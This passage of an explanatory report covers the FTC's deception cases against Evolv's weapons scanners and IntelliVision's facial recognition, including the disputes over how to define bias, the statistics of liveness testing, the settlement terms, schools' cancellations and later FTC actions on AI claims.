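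NIST's results are less direct evidence against the claim that the software could "detect faces of all ethnicities" without bias. Detecting a face means finding it in the picture before any matching happens. An algorithm could detect faces equally well across all groups and still mismatch people in some groups more often. For this claim, the allegation that the company had no supporting tests was probably stronger.

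### Does the case define "bias"?

Commissioner Ferguson supported the other two counts "without reservation" and wrote separately only about bias. He argued that the case does not define "bias", but that because IntelliVision had not defined it either, the company had to support its claim under every reasonable meaning of the word, including equal error rates.

Ferguson described the differences in IntelliVision's error rates as substantial, but the paragraph of the complaint that he cited says only that the rates differed. His argument works without the word "substantial", which makes the case sound better documented than it was.

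He listed several rival definitions, including one in which bias depends on whether the developers intended to discriminate. Nothing in the complaint suggests that IntelliVision did, so its claim might be true in this sense. But few customers would read it that way. The company said that its software "performs" with zero bias (in the FTC's paraphrase), which describes results, and a customer choosing a front-door lock is unlikely to be asking about the programmers' motives.

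Bias can also be defined by how diligently the developers tried to avoid artificial disparities during training. This definition fits IntelliVision's statement about multi-ethnic datasets well. The company could perhaps have supported that reading with records of who was in its training data, and the FTC did not allege that the data lacked diversity. But IntelliVision said it had used these datasets "to ensure no built-in bias", which means it also claimed the effort had succeeded, and evidence of a careful process would not support that claim.

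Ferguson also suggested that a disparity might not count as bias if it reflects an underlying reality, or a limit that is impossible or uneconomical to overcome. This matters more for software that predicts something like loan defaults, where the true rates may differ between groups. In face matching, whether two photos show the same person does not depend on the group.

Much of the disparity seems to come from how developers build and train their software, so they could probably reduce it. NIST attributes false matches primarily to anatomical similarity, but Grother and colleagues found that several algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern and had low false match rates for East Asian faces. If the disparity came only from the faces, the developer's location should not have mattered. A software company has a better defence for false non-matches caused by a badly placed or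 poorly exposed camera, because it may not control the camera.

Even "equal error rates" is imprecise, because the gap between groups can be measured in several ways. In the invented example above, it is a factor of ten, or 0.009 percentage points, or about 3.2 on NIST's ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean. Biometric Update reported that NIST compared five such statistics and found none perfectly suited to the task. One difficulty is that an algorithm with almost no errors for one group and very few for another can score worse than one that makes many errors for both.

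These disagreements matter much less for a claim of "zero" bias than they would if IntelliVision had advertised "low bias", because equal error rates mean the same thing under every measure. Ferguson's argument would be harder to apply to a vaguer claim, or to a measured gap small enough to be due to chance, since two groups in a finite test will almost never have exactly the same number of errors.

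A narrower claim about bias is easier to support. In 2022, the facial recognition company Corsight AI announced that its false match rates for men and women were equal between the Black and white test groups. Corsight specified the type of error and the groups compared, so a customer could check the claim against NIST's results. A general claim of zero bias would have been open to the same objection as IntelliVision's, because Corsight's false match rate for its worst group across all those tested was still 20.63 times the geometric mean.

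### Could a photo fool it?

A good photograph of a resident should match the resident's stored face, so accurate matching offers no protection against someone who holds up a photo. The system needs a separate check, called anti-spoofing or liveness detection, that a live person is in front of the camera.

IntelliVision added liveness detection in January 2019. Krishna Khadloya, a vice-president, said that 3D cameras were too expensive for most applications, so the company had built a test that worked with regular 2D cameras, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision beefs up its face recognition tech with liveness detection*. The trade magazine SDM reported that customers could choose between a fast setting and a more secure one that was slightly slower. The faster setting presumably let through some attempts that the slower one would have stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the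 website's promise, quoted in the FTC's complaint, that the system "cannot be fooled" by photos or videos.

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's tests of this feature were not sufficient for an unqualified claim. It did not allege that the company had no tests, or describe anyone fooling the feature. Some arithmetic shows how hard such a claim is to support.

Suppose a company tries 100 times to fool its system with photos and videos, and every attempt fails. If the true success rate for attackers were 3%, the chance of 100 independent attempts all failing would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 4.8%. So at 95% confidence, the company can rule out only success rates above about 3%, or one attempt in 33. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a single success, and no number of attempts would lower it to zero.

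The test attempts also have to resemble what an intruder would do. A hundred trials with paper photos reveal little about how the software would handle a video on a high-resolution tablet. Results can also differ between the secure and fast settings, so trials on the secure setting are weak evidence about the fast one.

The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had not assessed how its anti-spoofing performed across demographic groups. Doing so would have required a much larger test. If the 100 hypothetical attempts were split evenly among five groups, each group would have 20, and the system could stop all 20 in a group and still have a true failure rate of about 14% for that group.

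## What did the settlements require, and what happened afterwards?

Both companies accepted limits on what they could say about their products, and Evolv also had to let some schools leave their contracts early. Neither company had to pay a fine or refund its customers.

Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson signed the Evolv order on 5 December 2024. Its terms are attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The FTC could finalize the IntelliVision order without a judge. It invited public comments for 30 days and received none, and in January 2025 it announced that the commissioners had voted 5-0 to make the order final.

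| | Evolv | IntelliVision |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Any product | Facial recognition only |
| Claims | Weapons detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, testing, and any other important aspect of performance, including use of AI | Accuracy, effectiveness, differences between demographic groups, anti-spoofing |
| Evidence needed before a claim | Tests, studies or other expert evidence | Tests |
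| Records | Advertisements, complaints, proof of compliance | The same, plus detailed records of each test |
| Duration | Ban on unsupported claims is permanent; record-keeping lasts 10 years | 20 years; record-keeping lasts 15 |
| Payment | None | None |
| Offer to customers | Some schools could cancel | None |

### What the companies may still claim

The Evolv order also applies to the company's other products, such as its bag scanner, and to claims made through a product's name. The IntelliVision order is narrower and covers only facial recognition, although its definition includes software that infers mood or honesty from a person's face, which was not at issue in the case. If IntelliVision exaggerated the abilities of other software, the FTC would have to bring a new case under Section 5.

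Both orders require evidence produced objectively by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. Evolv's evidence must also be sufficient in light of everything else known on the subject, so the company cannot rely on a favourable study and ignore unfavourable ones. IntelliVision must keep any results that contradict its claims, along with the test method, the source of the images and any alterations made to them. It has to record the demographics and skin tones of the people pictured only "if applicable", but it could hardly support a claim about bias without that information.

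The orders leave the profession to decide what a good test is. For facial recognition, NIST's public tests are an obvious starting point. It is less clear what the accepted test would be for a scanner that is supposed to tell a knife from a laptop.

Neither order sets a minimum level of performance. Evolv may sell a scanner that misses four in ten large knives, as long as it does not misrepresent what the scanner can detect, and IntelliVision may sell software with different error rates for men and women. The orders therefore protect people entering a school only indirectly, by giving buyers more accurate information.

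The settlements make a second offence more expensive. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. But a court can hold Evolv in contempt if it breaks its order, and if IntelliVision breaks its own, it would face civil penalties, which were up to $51,744 per violation in late 2024. To check compliance, the FTC may question employees and have its staff pose as customers.

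### The offer to schools

Evolv had to offer cancellation to schools and school districts that contracted for Express between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. The order excluded any that had:

- run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying;
- bought 15 or more units; or
- ordered and installed more units over 45 days after first using Express.

The order does not explain these exclusions. Presumably a school that had tried the scanners for a month, or had ordered more, was relying less on the advertising. Excluding large buyers is harder to justify, since a district can rely on the same misleading brochure when it orders 15 scanners.

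The FTC wrote the notice and barred Evolv from adding any other message to the email. Schools had 60 days from receiving the notice to cancel through an online form, and could end their contracts immediately or at a convenient time, such as the end of term. They would owe nothing for the period after the contract ended, but would not get a refund of anything they had already paid.

In a statement reproduced in TipRanks' *Evolv sees $3.9M of ARR possibly impacted by right to cancel*, Evolv said the cancellation offer covered about 237 of its 5,323 scanners and $3.9 million of its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions), or roughly 4% of each.

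### Could the FTC require it?

The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC had the power to demand even this much. The agency sued Evolv under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. For many years the FTC also used this section to obtain money for customers, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that it could not. Section 19(b) allows courts to order refunds and to rescind (undo) or reform (rewrite) contracts, but the FTC had not sued under it.

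Holyoak argued that the cancellation offer was in effect one of these forbidden remedies. Evolv's contracts gave schools no right to cancel, so a school that left early would ordinarily owe the fees for the full term. The order created that right and stopped Evolv from collecting those fees, which in her view rewrote the contracts and amounted to a refund. Congress had mentioned such remedies in Section 19(b) but not in Section 13(b), and she took the omission to mean that Section 13(b) does not allow them.

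Ferguson called her view "sensible" but reached the opposite conclusion. Section 13(b) does not cover deception that is wholly in the past, but he found a continuing violation in Evolv's implicit threat to enforce contracts it had allegedly won through misrepresentation. He then argued that the remedy was a true injunction, because it ordered Evolv to send a notice and to stop collecting certain fees. Traditional rescission returns the customer's money and puts both sides back where they were before they signed, and the Evolv order did neither. Even so, Ferguson placed the order "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

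He also had a good answer to the point that the contracts contained no right to cancel. Under ordinary contract law, a customer who signs because of a material misrepresentation may withdraw regardless of what the contract says. If the FTC's allegations were true, the schools already had a right to leave, and the order spared them the expense of suing to establish it.

Holyoak replied with the example of a car buyer deceived by a dealer into taking an extended warranty and a service contract. She wrote that Ferguson's reasoning would let the FTC use an injunction to undo the purchase, and she doubted that the Supreme Court would accept this. The example somewhat overstates Ferguson's position, since he would cancel only what the buyer still owed. But under that limit, a school that paid each year could escape its remaining payments, while a school that had paid for four years in advance would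 get nothing, even though Evolv had deceived both in the same way.

The dispute remains unresolved. Evolv had agreed to the term, so the judge did not need to rule on whether the FTC could have obtained it at trial.

### Most schools stayed

Five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled, according to Evolv (2025). They had 24 scanners, worth about $445,000 a year, and all five asked to keep them until the end of the school year. Four other eligible customers bought ten more scanners between them.

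The savings were therefore small. Evolv said in its statement about the offer that the eligible schools' contracts had $10.5 million in revenue remaining in mid-2024, or about 2.7 years of payments. By the summer of 2025, about 1.7 years would have been left. If the five schools that cancelled were typical, they avoided paying roughly $750,000 in total.

Evolv presented the result as a sign of the scanners' value, and it does give that claim some support. The exclusions had removed many of the customers most likely to be happy, such as those that bought more after using the product, yet 60 of the remaining 65 stayed. But customers that cancelled got no refund, and a school that cancelled had to buy a replacement or go without. The least satisfied customers may also have left already, as Utica did when it removed its scanners after the stabbing.

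Some schools had done their own checks. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, interviewed a security director in Madera, California, who had police officers carry "every weapon imaginable" through the scanners before he relied on them. He was satisfied, though he said that small knives could get through on the lighter settings. A spokesperson for the schools in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said staff there regularly tested the scanners' accuracy and that the results had exceeded expectations. Neither district gave a detection rate. (The article's publisher is affiliated with an investment fund that held Evolv shares and so stood to gain from good news.)

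The same article gives figures for Dorchester County, Maryland, where seven months of screening produced 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. Assuming one alert per weapon, the false alarm rate was about 23%, and guards dealt with some 270 alerts for every weapon they found. False alarms from laptops and large school supplies frustrated staff and students, but on balance the community defended the system, and one person argued in an email that "Doing nothing was NOT an option." A school can reasonably prefer an imperfect scanner to none, but a decision not to cancel is little evidence that Express is a better choice than a cheaper metal detector.

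### Later sales

Evolv has kept growing. Evolv (2026) reported revenue of $43.8 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 34% on a year earlier, and 70 new customers. More than half of the increase came from selling equipment outright, which brings in revenue sooner than a subscription does. Annual recurring revenue, which is probably a better guide to growth, rose 20% to $132.7 million. The company's quarterly loss fell from $40.5 million to $9.3 million.

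Some of the buyers were federal agencies. Army Times reported in 2025 that the Department of Veterans Affairs had a subscription to Express, then valued at $372,000, at its Buffalo hospital and planned to install more scanners elsewhere. Comparable walk-through metal detectors cost less than $15,000 each. According to purchasing papers for hospitals in the Baltimore and Washington area, the AI meant that visitors would not have to take out "any of their personal items", which is very close to the promise the FTC had challenged. A Chicago hospital chose a competitor, Xtract One, for up to $1.3 million, but that company would not release its test results either, citing confidentiality agreements.

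The order required Evolv to notify only the eligible schools, so other customers could easily miss the case. Staff at the National Museum of the Marine Corps, which had a $350,390 Express system, told Army Times they first heard of the lawsuit from its reporter. They ran the scanner at maximum sensitivity, had frequent false alarms from umbrellas, phones and glasses cases, and had found no cost savings. But they liked how it looked, and it showed guards where on the body to search, which was quicker than using a handheld detector. In Bristol, Tennessee, where a federal grant paid for the scanners, the schools assigned two staff members to each archway and had students put laptops and binders on a table.

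Army Times also described a field study that IPVM and a privacy group, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, conducted at a large New York museum on a rainy day. Umbrellas raised the alarm rate to 50%, and guards did not respond to two-thirds of the alerts.

Even buyers who could have known about the case did not always examine it. In 2026, Central Current reported that Syracuse, New York, about an hour's drive from Utica, was considering Evolv for its city hall. A city spokesperson said visitors would not need to empty their pockets. The city's surveillance technology group voted 7-1 that the scanners did not need its review, after hearing that the police had done their own research and found "no red flags". One member had sent colleagues a list of Evolv's past problems but missed the vote. The city had not made a final decision.

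Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Evolv is following the order. An FTC spokesperson told Army Times that the agency cannot comment on a company's compliance. Evolv said it shares outside test results with prospective customers but declined to give the reporter a copy.

### The investors' lawsuits

Evolv's shareholders recovered more than its school customers did. They sued over Evolv's statements about how well its scanners worked and over its accounting, which the company had admitted in October 2024 was wrong for some sales. The parties agreed to settle for $15 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026), this was about 9% of the most the investors could have hoped to win. Because the settlement covers both issues, it does not show how much the claims about weapons detection cost the company.

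According to Evolv's *Notes to the Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), insurers were to pay $14.3 million of the total and Evolv about $0.7 million. The court gave preliminary approval in April 2026 and scheduled a final hearing for 24 September. An inquiry into Evolv's marketing by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, was still open, according to the notes. The Justice Department had told Evolv in August 2025 that it was no longer investigating the company.

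Other shareholders sued Evolv's directors and officers on the company's behalf. Their proposed settlement might do more for future customers, because it would change how Evolv supervises its advertising. According to Evolv's *Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2026), for five years the board would have to discuss compliance with the FTC order at least once a year, and the company's top lawyer would have to meet marketing staff annually to go over claims about Express. The court scheduled a hearing on the settlement for 21 October 2026.

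### The FTC after Levine

Levine left the FTC in early 2025, when Ferguson became its chairman. The agency continued to bring cases over claims about AI performance. In April 2025, it announced a settlement with Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing. Guessing would score about 50% if AI had written half of the texts. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, although Workado marketed the tool for much wider use. As with Evolv and IntelliVision, the order requires the company to have evidence before it makes such claims again.

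The new leadership was less willing to hold a company responsible for what other people might do with its AI. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the writing-tool company whose case Ferguson and Holyoak had opposed.

In July 2026, the FTC used the deception law in a more novel way when it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. His order cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example of one that might force models to produce false results.

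To judge Evolv's advertising, the FTC could compare what the company promised with the evidence in the company's files. It is harder to identify a misled customer when a developer adjusts a model to comply with a state law and says so openly. The FTC would have to argue that the altered answers are themselves deceptive, or that the developer implicitly promises unadjusted answers. It would also need to know which answer was accurate, which may itself be in dispute when the model makes a prediction about a job applicant or a borrower. A policy statement does not bind the courts, so a judge could reject the FTC's view and leave the state law in force.
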